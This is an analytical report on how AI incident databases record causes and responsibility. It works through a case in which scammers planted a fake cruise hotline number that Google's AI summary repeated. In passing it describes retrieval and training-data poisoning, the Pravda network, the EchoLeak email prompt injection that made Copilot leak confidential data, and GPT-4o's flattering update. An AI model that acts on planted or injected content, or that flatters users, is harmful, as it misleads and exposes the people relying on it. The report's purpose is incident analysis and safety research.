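| Mechanism | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer built the system to do harm |
| AI misuse | Someone used the system for harm against the developer's intentions |
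| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack made the system behave harmfully |
| AI failures | The system made an error, malfunctioned or produced biased output |
| Failures of human oversight | People supervising the system did not catch or overrule its mistakes |
| Integration harm | A working system did harm because of the setting in which someone used it |

Hoffmann separates attacks from failures by asking whether an attacker caused the behaviour. Attacks include stealing sensitive data, degrading a model's performance, shutting it down, and bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. A failure is behaviour that the developer, deployer and user generally did not expect. Hoffmann counts generative AI systems that spread misinformation as failures, which suggests that a false answer from a chatbot is a failure unless there is evidence that someone caused it.

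Planted content may not count as an attack even when someone caused the answer. In 2017, antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search then showed the pictures to people who searched for that phrase. No such product exists, so the phrase was a data void. Hoffmann classifies the case as misuse. The groups exploited the search engine's normal operation and did not break into anything.

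The cruise hotline case is very similar, so a coder who follows this precedent should choose misuse. But Hoffmann's definition of misuse fits both cases awkwardly, because it places the harmful intent with the system's user or operator. The people who labelled the pictures were neither, at least when they labelled them. The AI Incident Database's deployer field is an awkward fit for the same reason.

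Integration harm covers some cases in which no one tried to deceive the system. During the pandemic, search engines promoted anti-vaccine misinformation while working much as their designers intended. The people who wrote that material were mostly addressing human readers, so it would be odd to say they had misused a search engine. The bee story is closer to an AI failure, because the system treated a joke as fact.

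Hoffmann's scheme allows several mechanisms per incident. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 89 involved an AI failure. Another 48 were either harm by design or misuse, but too little was known about the AI system to say which. Hoffmann accepts that intent is a matter of degree, with negligence and recklessness falling between intentional and unintentional harm. In borderline cases, the report assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise, a default MIT's scheme lacks.

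### Responsible entities

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) stud
ied 202 privacy and ethics incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, nearly all from 2023 and 2024. It recorded the cause and the responsible entity separately, so a coder could give a platform's lack of an AI policy as the cause and a malicious person as the responsible entity. It also allowed joint responsibility.

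| Responsible entity | Incidents |
|---|---|
| AI developer company and its partners | 67 |
| Malicious human | 51 |
| AI-adopting organisation | 38 |
| AI-adopting government authority | 20 |
| AI algorithm | 14 |
| Large dataset organisation | 9 |
| User who misinterpreted the output | 1 |
| No information | 18 |

The counts add up to 218, so at most 16 of the 202 incidents can have more than one responsible entity. Allowing coders to name several agents evidently does not ensure that they will often do so.

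The category of large dataset organisations includes data repositories, social media platforms and online forums. None of the other schemes has a category like it. It would fit Common Crawl or a forum full of fake numbers, but in the study it is associated mainly with the unauthorised sale of user data. Malicious humans are defined as people who exploit or misuse AI systems, which includes hostile content suppliers but not mistaken ones.

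Hadan and colleagues argue that false output often results from developers using problematic training data, and that earlier work blamed the AI system too readily. Their sample offers little support for the first claim, because only one of the 202 incidents involved a problematic training dataset. Their criticism of earlier work is stronger, because they held the algorithm responsible in 7% of incidents, whereas MIT's entity code is "AI" in 71%.

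Those percentages come from different databases, and privacy cases often involve a company's decision to use people's data, but the gap is large enough that the coding question probably contributed too. Asking which entity is responsible leads coders towards people and companies, while asking what a source presents as the cause often leads them to the system named in the headline.

The table shows where each candidate would go. Some entries are a judgement, because none of the schemes had planted content mainly in view.

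| Candidate | MIT entity | AI Incident Database field | Hadan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content supplier | Human | Deployer | Malicious human |
| Joking or mistaken supplier | Human | None | None |
| Archive, index or host site | Human or Other | Implicated systems | Large dataset organisation |
| Developer | Human | Developer | AI developer company |
| Deployer | Human | Deployer | AI-adopting organisation or government authority |
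| User | Human | Harmed party or deployer | User misinterpretation or malicious human |
| AI system | AI | Implicated systems | AI algorithm |

### Rules for picking one cause

The but-for test that editors already use to decide whether an AI system belongs in the database can't identify the main cause, because too many candidates pass it. The loss would probably not have happened without the scammers, without the AI summary, or without Rivlin's call, so all three pass.

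The but-for test can also exclude too much. Suppose three web pages carry the same false number, and any one of them would be enough for a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot would still repeat the number if one page were removed, so none of the pages counts as a cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test called NESS that avoids this result, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares it with a mathematical approach. Under NESS, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each page qualifies, because it and the chatbot's design would have been enough without the other two. But even more candidates qualify as causes under NESS than under the but-for test, so it does not help a coder choose among them.

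The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who means to do harm normally displaces earlier causes. On this view, if a gardener leaves a ladder out and a burglar climbs it, the burglar caused the theft.

Under this rule, the scammers are the causal agent in the cruise case. They posted their number after Google had decided to show AI summaries, so their act displaces Google's decision as the cause. The summary came later, but it cannot displace their act because it was not a deliberate human act. Rivlin's call does not displace it either, because the call was free but not informed. He thought he was calling the cruise line.

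The rule is less decisive for the training route. When someone plants an article and a developer later trains a model on it, the developer's failure to filter the data remains a cause, because the deliberate act displaces only causes that came before it. The developer's failure was not intended to do harm, so it does not displace the article's supplier, and both remain causal agents.

Hart and Honoré also recognised that a person can be responsible for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm, for example by leaving a house unlocked after promising to lock it. Critics of Google could say that a company that puts one phone number at the top of the page has taken on a similar duty. A more practical objection is that if coders always name the deceiver, the codes for planted content will be the same whether or not companies check their sources.

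Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe found in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that when people pick one cause out of many, they tend to choose whatever broke a norm. The norm need not be a moral one. In one of their examples, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch its battery at the same time. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch the battery, and people mostly say that the other one caused the problem.

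This helps explain the disagreement about the cruise case. The scammers broke the law, so anyone can see them as the cause. People who think a search company should check phone numbers also see Google as a cause. Two coders with different expectations of Google can therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about the cause.

Hitchcock and Knobe's finding describes how people judge causes, and a coder need not treat it as a rule. But it can affect comparisons of codes over time. If checking phone numbers becomes standard practice, a missing check will look more like a cause in 2028 than it did in 2025.

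### Calculating degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give each cause a degree of responsibility instead of choosing one cause. The degree is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

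The three web pages work in a similar way. Suppose that one person wrote all of them and that the company had no step for verifying phone numbers, although such a step would have caught this one. Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ stand for the pages, V for verification and H for the harm:

H = (P₁ or P₂ or P₃) and not V

Removing one page would prevent the harm only if the other two were removed first, so k is 2 and each page has a degree of 1/3. Without the author there would be no pages, so k is 0 and the author's degree is 1. Adding the verification step would also have prevented the harm without any other change, so the missing step has a degree of 1.

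| Cause | Other changes needed first (k) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three pages | 2 | 1/3 |
| The single author of all three pages | 0 | 1 |
| The missing verification step | 0 | 1 |
| Variation: each of three unconnected authors | 2 | 1/3 |
| Variation: one page, if the chatbot needed two pages to agree | 1 | 1/2 |

These degrees of responsibility can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the blame. Here the author and the missing step tie, so the degrees do not settle which to name as the causal agent. But a supplier cannot lower its own degree by publishing more copies. The same reasoning favours naming the operators of the Pravda network over any one of its roughly 150 sites. If three forums each failed to delete one of the pages, each forum has a degree of 1/3, which suggests why the sites that hosted a fake number are weaker candidates than the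 company that repeated it.

The results depend heavily on what the coder includes in the causal model. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model includes only the two throws, both children are causes. A better model also includes which rock hit the bottle, in which case Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. Similarly, if a company's logs showed that the chatbot had read only one of the three pages but would otherwise have used another, the page it read would keep its 1/3 and the other two would drop to 0.

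Missing safeguards are a bigger problem. The absence of any safeguard that would have prevented the harm by itself gets a degree of 1. A coder could list the lack of a warning from Rivlin's bank, a block by his phone company and a label on the AI summary, and each would get the same degree as the scammers. Halpern reviews a refinement that accounts for what is normal or typical, which would give more weight to the absence of a routine check than to the absence of one that nobody uses. This brings back the disagreement about norms, but the coder at least has to state which safeguards count as normal.

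Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they knew. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient through an unknown side effect may have a degree of responsibility of 1 but little blame. They add that what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor knew, especially in law.

For a company without a verification step, blame in this sense can rise from one incident to the next. If its staff reasonably thought before launch that the missing step had a one in ten chance of being decisive in a fraud, the company's blame would be 0.1. After newspapers had reported several frauds, its blame would be close to 1, although its degree of responsibility would be the same for each loss.

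Some evidence suggests that the formula matches ordinary judgement. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of people played a game that involved counting triangles. The formula predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than either a simple but-for rule or a rule that considered only how wrong each player's count was. However, the game involved no malicious players. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so a fraudster and a careless company can get the same number, and the formula cannot help with MIT's intent field.

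### Choosing a value

A coder using the MIT fields should follow the source rather than these theories, because the entity field records what the source presents as the main cause. If an article is mostly about scammers, the entity is "Human" even if the coder blames Google's system. If the article gives a person and the AI system equal weight, the entity is "Other" under the field's definition. Only eight of the 988 incidents have that value, which seems low given how many parties these cases involve.

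Sometimes the article blames two groups of people, such as scammers who lied and a company that failed to check. The entity is then clearly "Human", but the intent is mixed, so "Other" is the best value for intent.

Some schemes let the coder choose the agent. For these, Hart and Honoré's rule is the best starting point for planted content, because coders who expect different things of Google can use it and reach the same answer. The coder should name the content supplier if there is evidence that the supplier meant to deceive. Without such evidence, the next choice is the developer or deployer, if the source identifies a specific check that the company skipped. The AI system is the right choice if it added or distorted the claim itself. If none of these applies, the coder should choose "unknown" rather than guess.

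Naming only the supplier leaves out any missing safeguard, so the coder's notes should also name whoever was best placed to stop the false claim. The notes should state which rule the coder used, because otherwise a later analyst cannot tell whether two codes differ because the facts differ or because the coders had different ideas of what a cause is.

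## One case under each scheme, and under a form that records several causes

The cruise hotline case is useful for comparing schemes because people agree on most of its facts. If its codes differ between two schemes, the difference probably comes from the schemes rather than the evidence.

### The hotline case under each scheme

Few codes for Incident 1187 are public. In the table, "published" means the AI Incident Database or the OECD has released the codes. "New" means nobody has, and the value comes from applying the scheme's definitions to The Washington Post's article. A dash means the fields in the first column do not hold a stage or an agent.

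The new values are based on the assumption that Google's summary got the number from a search. That is likely, because AI Overviews summarises search results, but only OpenAI has commented on the pages behind its answers.

| Fields | Stage | Agent | Status and reason | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT entity, intent and timing | Post-deployment | Human; intent "Other" | New: the article blames scammers and Google, and concerns a product in public use | Which people, and whether anyone skipped a check |
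| MIT domain and subdomains | – | – | Published: 3.1, with 4.3 and 7.3; software chose them and no person has corrected them | Who acted, and when |
| AI Incident Database roles | – | Google and OpenAI as developers; scammers as deployers | Published: editors count attackers as deployers | The main cause |
| Editors' three lenses | – | Scammers (misuse, security); AI system (failure) | New: the guide lets the lenses overlap | Which of the three matters most |
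| OECD monitor | – | – | Published, for similar scams: the entries code harm, victims and task | Why the harm happened |
| CSET harm categories | – | – | New: tangible harm that occurred, because scammers charged Rivlin's card | Why the harm happened |
| GMF technical causes | – | – | New: reliance on unreliable pages, "known" for ChatGPT and "potential" for Google | The people and companies |
| CSET mechanisms of harm | – | Scammers, under "AI misuse" | New: Hoffmann coded a similar trick on image search as misuse | Google's part, unless the coder adds "AI failure" |
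| Hadan and colleagues' responsible entities | – | Malicious human, jointly with AI developer company | New: the article blames both and the scheme allows both | The order of events |
| NIST attack categories | Deployment | An outside attacker | New: knowledge base poisoning is the nearest category, because the posts contained no known instructions | Google's design choices |
| ATLAS techniques | – | An outside attacker | New: RAG Poisoning covers false content that a system retrieves | Google's design choices |
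| OWASP list, 2025 | – | – | New: "misinformation" is the closest entry, but none fits exactly | Whether anyone lied |
| Four-value agency scheme | – | "Malicious" | New: the scammers meant to defraud people | Google's possible negligence |

Only the MIT and NIST rows have a stage. The stages match because the system found the number and gave it to Rivlin at almost the same moment. They can differ when months pass between those two steps.

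The MIT entity is the hardest value to choose. "Human" fits best because most of the article is about two human causes, the scammers' methods and Google's failure to guard against them. The scammers acted on purpose and Google did not, so "Other" is the best value for intent. A coder who gave a lot of weight to the headline, which begins with "Google's AI", could instead enter "AI" and "Unintentional", as the software did for NewsGuard's 2024 audit.

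The forums and review sites are almost entirely missing. The AI Incident Database could list them as implicated systems, but its record of the case lists only ChatGPT and Google AI Overviews. One of Hadan and colleagues' categories includes online forums, although the article gives little reason to hold a forum responsible.

### The same case without a search

Suppose the system had instead learned the number from the same kind of forum post during training and had answered Rivlin without searching. This is hard to imagine for AI Overviews, which is part of a search engine, but a chatbot with search turned off could do it. The Meta model that DFRLab tested reproduced phone numbers from its training data.

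| | Number found by search | Number learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| MIT entity, intent and timing | Human, Other, Post-deployment | The same |
| MIT main subdomain | 3.1 | The same |
| AI Incident Database deployer | Scammers | Probably the same |
| Hadan and colleagues | Malicious human and developer | The same |
| GMF technical cause | Reliance on unreliable pages | Unreliable training data |
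| CSET mechanism | AI misuse | Probably AI failure |
| NIST | Deployment; knowledge base poisoning | Training; data poisoning |
| ATLAS | RAG Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning |
| OWASP, 2025 | No exact match | Data and model poisoning |
| When the fault entered the system | After release | Before release |
| Company's last chance to prevent the harm | August 2025 | August 2025 |

The harm codes from CSET and the OECD would not change either. An analyst with only the MIT codes could not tell the two versions apart, and so could not tell whether deleting the forum posts would have protected the next caller.

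The company's last chance to act stays the same because Google and OpenAI run these models on their own servers, so either could have blocked the number in its answers long after training.

The new security codes depend on what the scammers intended. People who post fake hotline numbers usually want search engines to display them, so an answer based on a search is close to what they intended. A post that ends up in training data may be there by accident. In that case, NIST's and ATLAS's categories would not apply, because both require an attacker, and "AI failure" would be the better CSET code.

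The deployer role would also be harder to defend. Atherton and McGregor include in this role people who "intentionally used the system", which hardly describes someone who posted a number before the model existed.

### How aviation records several causes

Aviation safety researchers have dealt with a similar problem. Estimates in 2000 attributed 70 to 80% of aviation accidents at least partly to human error, but the label "pilot error" gave airlines little idea of what to change. In *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) argue that accidents do not have a single cause and that even choosing a "primary" one is "fraught with problems".

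Their system, HFACS, builds on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Reason distinguished active failures, which people commit just before an accident, from latent failures, which may go unnoticed for weeks or longer. HFACS divides these into four levels, and investigators work backwards from the accident:

| Level | What investigators look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; routine and exceptional violations of rules |
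| Preconditions | The crew's mental and physical state, limits of ability, poor coordination, lack of preparation |
| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisors' own violations |
| Organisational influences | Money, staff and equipment; working climate; procedures and oversight |

In January 1982, for example, an airliner crashed into the Potomac River near Washington, DC. The first officer had repeatedly told the captain that the engine instruments looked abnormal, but the captain took off anyway, in icing conditions and without enough thrust. The take-off was the unsafe act. Shappell and Wiegmann think the airline's pairing of the two pilots may have been equally responsible, because junior co-pilots find it hard to challenge domineering captains. The official report did not specifically address the pairing.

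If a pilot broke a rule that everyone habitually broke, HFACS also requires the investigator to go up a level and find out who failed to enforce it.

The hotline case seems to fit the HFACS category for failing to correct a known problem well. The Washington Post's reporter writes that Google has long known about people finding fake customer service numbers in its results. But HFACS assumes that everyone belongs to the same chain of command, or at least works in the same system. Its "violations" are breaches by crew members or supervisors, so it has no obvious place for a scammer who has never worked for Google. It also has no place for an error by the AI system itself.

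### Causes of AI agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts the aviation approach to AI agents and divides causes into three groups. System factors are the same whenever people use the agent, while contextual factors depend on the particular situation. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent did. They are the causes closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

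| Group | What it covers | Hotline case | If the system had learned the number in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects a model to users and tools) | Possibly a missing check on phone numbers | False training data, or data poisoning if someone planted it for that purpose |
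| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available | False information on web pages | None known |
| Cognitive errors | Failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or action | A conclusion from misleading information | Unclear without access to the model |

AI Overviews does little besides answer questions, so it is barely an agent, but much of the framework also applies to other AI systems. Unlike the MIT codes, the framework separates the two versions of the case. Ezell and colleagues accept that system and context can be hard to distinguish, and advise analysts to choose whichever group best helps them find a remedy.

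They also give an example in which even the developer struggled to find one cause. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. A coder who had to choose one of those changes as the cause would probably have been wrong.

However, the framework treats a false web page as part of the agent's surroundings, so a coder can record that the information was bad without recording the scammers who planted it.

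### The Agent Incident Registry

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) apply a more detailed scheme to 487 public records of agent-related events from 2022 to 2026. They began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source and a supporting word-for-word quotation. They disclose a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for AI agents.

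Coders have to consider the same mechanism fields for every record: the part of the system involved, its degree of autonomy, what started the event, the causal role, the consequences, and any safeguard and whether it failed. If the source does not contain the answer, the coder marks the field as missing. If the source mentions no safeguard, the coder enters "unknown" in that field, since the system may have had one.

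The causal role has four values:

- **Agent acted** (380 records): the system took the important step without a human choice in between.
- **AI as target** (69 records): someone exposed or exploited the AI system.
- **Human acted on output** (36 records): a person relied on what the system produced.
- **Elicitation only** (2 records): someone merely got the system to give a response.

Rivlin's case belongs under "human acted on output", because the harm would not have happened if he had not called. MIT's entity field has no such value, so a coder has to choose between the person and the AI system, although the harm required both.

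The registry still allows only one causal role per record, but coders can flag that role as debatable, and they did so for 113 of the 487 records. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues found that this share could range from 27% to 42%, depending on which flagged records were counted in that group. MIT's published codes have no such flag, so nobody can calculate a similar range from them.

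The registry allows several mechanisms per record, taken from OWASP's separate list for AI agents. Two fit the hotline case: "memory and context poisoning", which covers corrupted material that a system retrieves, and "human-agent trust exploitation", which covers a person relying on a false answer. Of the 451 records within that list's scope, 350 have more than one mechanism. Hadan and colleagues' coders could also name more than one responsible entity but seldom did. The comparison is imperfect because fixed rules added many of the registry's codes, but prompting coders with rules probably leads them to record more causes.

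If the chatbot had learned the number in training, the case might not qualify for the registry. Every record must involve something specific to agents, such as retrieval or tool use, and an answer from the chatbot's weights may involve neither.

### A short form for the whole chain

None of these designs quite suits planted content. HFACS has no place for outsiders, nor does Ezell and colleagues' framework for the person who wrote the page, and the registry records only one causal role. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template that lets people tick several suspected factors, but they would have to list a scammer under "external factors".

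A short form can combine the useful parts. As in HFACS, the coder starts from the harm and works backwards. Each act gets its own row with six entries: the actor, the act, the stage, a safeguard that could have stopped it, the evidence, and the coder's confidence that the act took place as described. An act belongs on the form if the harm probably would not have happened without it. If the coder is unsure, they can include the act and mark it "unknown".

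A coder could always think of another safeguard, so the form should include only those that a source proposes or that the organisation clearly had the means to apply.

Rivlin searched for "royal caribbean customer service phone number 24 hours usa", according to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*. The rows below broadly follow the false number from the scammers to the charge on Rivlin's card, but they are not in strict date order.

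| Actor | Act | Stage | Safeguard | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scammers, names unknown | Posted their number as a cruise line's | Post-deployment; date unknown | None proposed | The Post describes how such scams usually work; OpenAI referred to "abusive content" | Probable |
| Owners of forums or review sites | Carried the posts | Post-deployment; date unknown | Remove false business numbers | The Post found a forum that linked the number to several cruise lines | Probable |
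| Google | Let AI Overviews answer phone number searches from the open web | Unknown; possibly before launch | Use only vetted business data, or show no summary | Two search experts' comments; Google's promise of improvements | Probable |
| Google AI Overviews | Highlighted the false number | Post-deployment | Check the number against vetted data | Rivlin's account; the Post found Google giving the number for other cruise lines | Probable |
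| Royal Caribbean | Made its real number hard to find in its app | Post-deployment | Display the number clearly | Rivlin could not find it; the company says its apps show it | Unknown |
| Rivlin | Called and gave his card details | Post-deployment | Check the links beside the summary | His own account | Known |
| The impostor on the phone | Took the card details and charged the card | Post-deployment | Card issuer queries an unfamiliar payee | Rivlin's account | Known |

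The first row is only "probable" because nobody has shown how this number got onto the web. The Washington Post explains the usual method, and the number's appearance under several cruise lines' names fits that method, but an honest mistake by a forum user could explain some of the posts.

The form omits OpenAI, although the published record lists it as a developer. ChatGPT gave the reporter the same number, but Rivlin found the number through Google, so ChatGPT did not contribute to the only known loss. If someone else had lost money after asking ChatGPT, that loss would need its own form.

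Google defended AI Overviews by saying that it works well for common searches and that queries like this one are rarer. The words "24 hours usa" may have made Rivlin's search unusual, but looking for a large company's phone number is ordinary. This makes a missing check on phone numbers a more plausible cause, though it does not show how Google's system chose the number.

The impostor's row helps explain why Rivlin stayed on the line. The man knew the prices and pickup points for shuttles in Venice, and offered to waive the shuttle fees. Rivlin noticed an unfamiliar company name on the charge, but the impostor had plausible answers to his questions about the payment. None of the schemes in the first table has a place for this part of the fraud, which would have worked the same way wherever Rivlin had found the number.

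If the system had learned the number in training, a row for the company that trained it on the posts would replace the row for Google's decision about search. The new row would list pre-deployment as the stage and a filter on the training data as the safeguard. The rows for the scammers, Rivlin and the impostor would stay the same. The change would therefore appear in the form but not in the MIT codes.

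### What the form costs

The most obvious drawback of Rivlin's form is the time it takes to fill in. It has seven rows of six entries, or 42 in total, compared with three in MIT's causal scheme. The 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 would require 6,216 entries instead of 444.

Software could draft the rows. Sidhu and colleagues mention work by Simon Mylius in which language models suggested causes from incident reports. But a model filling 42 boxes from one newspaper article may well fill some with guesses, so a person would still have to check each entry against the source.

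Outsiders also cannot obtain many of the facts, so requiring a field can show that information is missing but cannot supply it. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 390 of the 487 records have no information about whether a safeguard worked, and the field for the tools an agent could use is "unknown" in every record.

Ezell and colleagues had the same problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public accounts, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether the model had misattributed the instructions to the user or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two errors might need different fixes, but only someone with Microsoft's records could have told them apart.

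Even a company's own records may not last. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days. They recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs more time. For the hotline case, the most useful log would be the list of pages that Google's system read before it answered Rivlin.

The form would also make comparison with older data harder. If an incident from 2024 is recorded with one cause and an incident from 2027 with seven, a chart of causes by year will show a large increase even if nothing has changed. Coders cannot easily fill in the form for old cases, because many of the web pages and logs will be gone. The simplest solution is to keep the MIT codes for every incident and add the form. Analysts should then report the share of incidents that include a given cause, rather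 than its share of all recorded causes.

A more serious worry is that a long list of causes may make everyone's part look small. Google could blame the forums, the forums could blame the scammers, and Royal Caribbean could blame Google. Shappell and Wiegmann insist that looking for causes higher up does not reduce the crew's responsibility, but an organisation under criticism may still use the results to excuse itself. Shappell and Wiegmann also report early signs that HFACS helped the US Navy and Marine Corps choose better safety measures. However, they designed HFACS themselves, and military investigators can question the people involved, which a coder working from news reports usually cannot do.

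The coder can reduce this risk by naming, below the table, one organisation that should act first. In the hotline case, that should be Google. The reporter found the same number listed for Disney and Princess cruises, so a check by Google could have protected people searching for any of these companies, while a check by Royal Caribbean or a single forum would have protected only some customers. Experts quoted in the article also say Google already has the necessary data.

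This choice is separate from naming the main cause. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the scammers are still the causal agent. But they won't fix the problem, so the form needs separate entries for who caused the harm and who should prevent the next case.

### When one cause is enough

A single code per incident is good enough for broad counts over many incidents. For example, one agent code is enough to estimate what share of incidents involved someone who meant to deceive, provided that all the coders used the same rule. Filling in seven rows for each case would add work without improving the estimate much.

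A single code is also enough when only one party matters or when the evidence is very thin. The journalist who invented the hot dog ranking planned the experiment and wrote the false page, and nobody lost money. If the only source for a case is a short news item, most of the form would be filled in as "unknown", and a single code with a note about the missing evidence would be just as useful.

One code is not enough for deciding what to fix or how well a company behaved. A reader could take "Human, post-deployment" to mean that Google could have done nothing, or forget the fraud after seeing "AI, post-deployment". The longer form is worth the effort when at least two organisations had a realistic chance to prevent the harm and there is some evidence about both. The hotline case meets that standard because Google and the forums each had such a chance, though the evidence about the forums is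 weaker.

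## Checking whether coders agree

A count of causes is of little use if another coder would have produced a different count. The usual check is to have two coders classify the same incidents separately and compare their codes. With the MIT codes, one of the coders is a language model, so we need to check both whether people agree with each other and whether the model's codes match people's codes.

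### How the software assigns the MIT codes

Simon Mylius described the original pipeline in April 2025 in a post for the AI Incident Database. For each incident, the software called a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice. In the first call, the model summarised the incident, identified the harms and assigned the domain, subdomain and causal codes. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm. The software stored a short justification for every decision and rated its confidence in each incident's analysis, based partly on whether the reports contained enough information.

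Mylius gave the second call only structured information about the harms, because commentary in the original reports was contributing to misclassifications. The causal codes come from the first call, which uses the raw reports, so a journalist's slant can still affect them.

Mylius also spot-checked the results and estimated that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a person's. The post gives no similar estimate for the causal codes.

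### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested the causal codes in a June 2026 pilot study. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified 10 incidents under five taxonomies. The sample had one incident from each of MIT's seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers coded each incident for entity, intent and timing, which made 30 causal ratings. They worked separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating.

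The researchers compared eight language models with this consensus. One was Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. The others were three more Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two Google models (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B), OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. For the causal fields, the researchers measured exact match, the share of ratings on which two coders chose the same value.

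With the instructions unchanged, every model agreed with the consensus clearly more often than the two reviewers had agreed with each other. The reviewers must therefore have disagreed on at least a few of the 30 causal ratings, because no model could have exceeded perfect agreement.

That baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because a consensus is easier to match than another individual. Suppose the reviewers agreed on 24 of the 30 ratings, or 80%, and settled the other six through discussion, three in each reviewer's favour. Each reviewer would then match the consensus on 27 ratings, or 90%. A model that matched it on 26 would beat the human baseline of 80% while doing worse than both humans. These numbers are invented, but the problem affects any study that compares models with a consensus and people with each other. A fairer test would also compare each model with each reviewer's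 original answers.

The reviewers agreed less on some other taxonomies. For severity of harm, their agreement was 0.31 on a weighted form of kappa, which penalizes near misses less than large disagreements. For risk levels under the EU AI Act it was 0.56, and four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The researchers then had Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every taxonomy. However, this second test used the same 10 incidents that had prompted the clarifications. The MIT AI Risk Initiative plans to hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for future checks.

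The researchers also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it repeated its answer. Averaged over the five taxonomies, this self-consistency ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. At 69%, running the model again could easily change a code. High self-consistency is necessary but proves little, since a model that entered "post-deployment" for every incident would score 100%.

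A more basic limit is that the reviewers could use only the reports collected in the AI Incident Database, and not anything they already knew about the incident. This was the right way to compare them with software that reads the same reports, but it means the pilot tested only whether coders interpreted press accounts the same way. Two coders who read only Meduza's article on the Pravda network would probably agree that the network's stories had entered the chatbots' training data, although the audit behind the article had not tested this.

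On the tracker's page for individual incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. The pilot's causal results are consistent with that. But only three of the pilot's 10 incidents came from the misinformation and malicious actors domains, where the software put the Pravda and hotline cases, so the pilot is very weak evidence about planted content.

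### Why 96% agreement can be weak

Exact match has another weakness, which is that coders sometimes agree by luck. The risk is greatest in a field where nearly every incident has the same value, as with MIT's timing field. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

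Of the 988 incidents with a timing value in the AI Incident Database, 958 are post-deployment, 22 are pre-deployment and 8 are "Other". As proportions, these are 0.9696, 0.0223 and 0.0081. Now imagine two coders who never read a report and assign values at random in these proportions. The chance that both choose "post-deployment" is 0.9696 × 0.9696, and the same goes for the other two values, so their expected agreement is:

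Pₑ = 0.9696² + 0.0223² + 0.0081² = 0.9402 + 0.0005 + 0.0001 = 0.9408

They would agree about 94% of the time. If two real coders with the same proportions agreed on 96% of incidents, their kappa would be:

κ = (0.96 − 0.9408) / (1 − 0.9408) = 0.0192 / 0.0592 ≈ 0.32

On a widely used scale, 0.32 is only "fair". The same 96% would mean much more in MIT's other two causal fields, where the values are more evenly spread:

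| Field | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if coders agree on 96% |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 94% | 0.32 |
| Entity | 58% | 0.90 |
| Intent | 50% | 0.92 |

This is why a single exact-match score for all 30 causal ratings in the MIT pilot is hard to interpret. Someone who entered "AI", "Unintentional" and "Post-deployment" every time would match about 75% of the published causal codes. The pilot's 10 incidents may have had a different mix, but if they were typical, a score of 80% would be only about five points better than entering the same three codes every time.

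The same thing happens with real coders. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) had two people label how organisations responded to AI incidents. For one rare label, "Conflict of Interest Protections", the two agreed on 97% of 300 records, but kappa was only 0.17. Nearly all of the agreement came from 290 records where neither coder used the label. Both used it on only one of the other ten.

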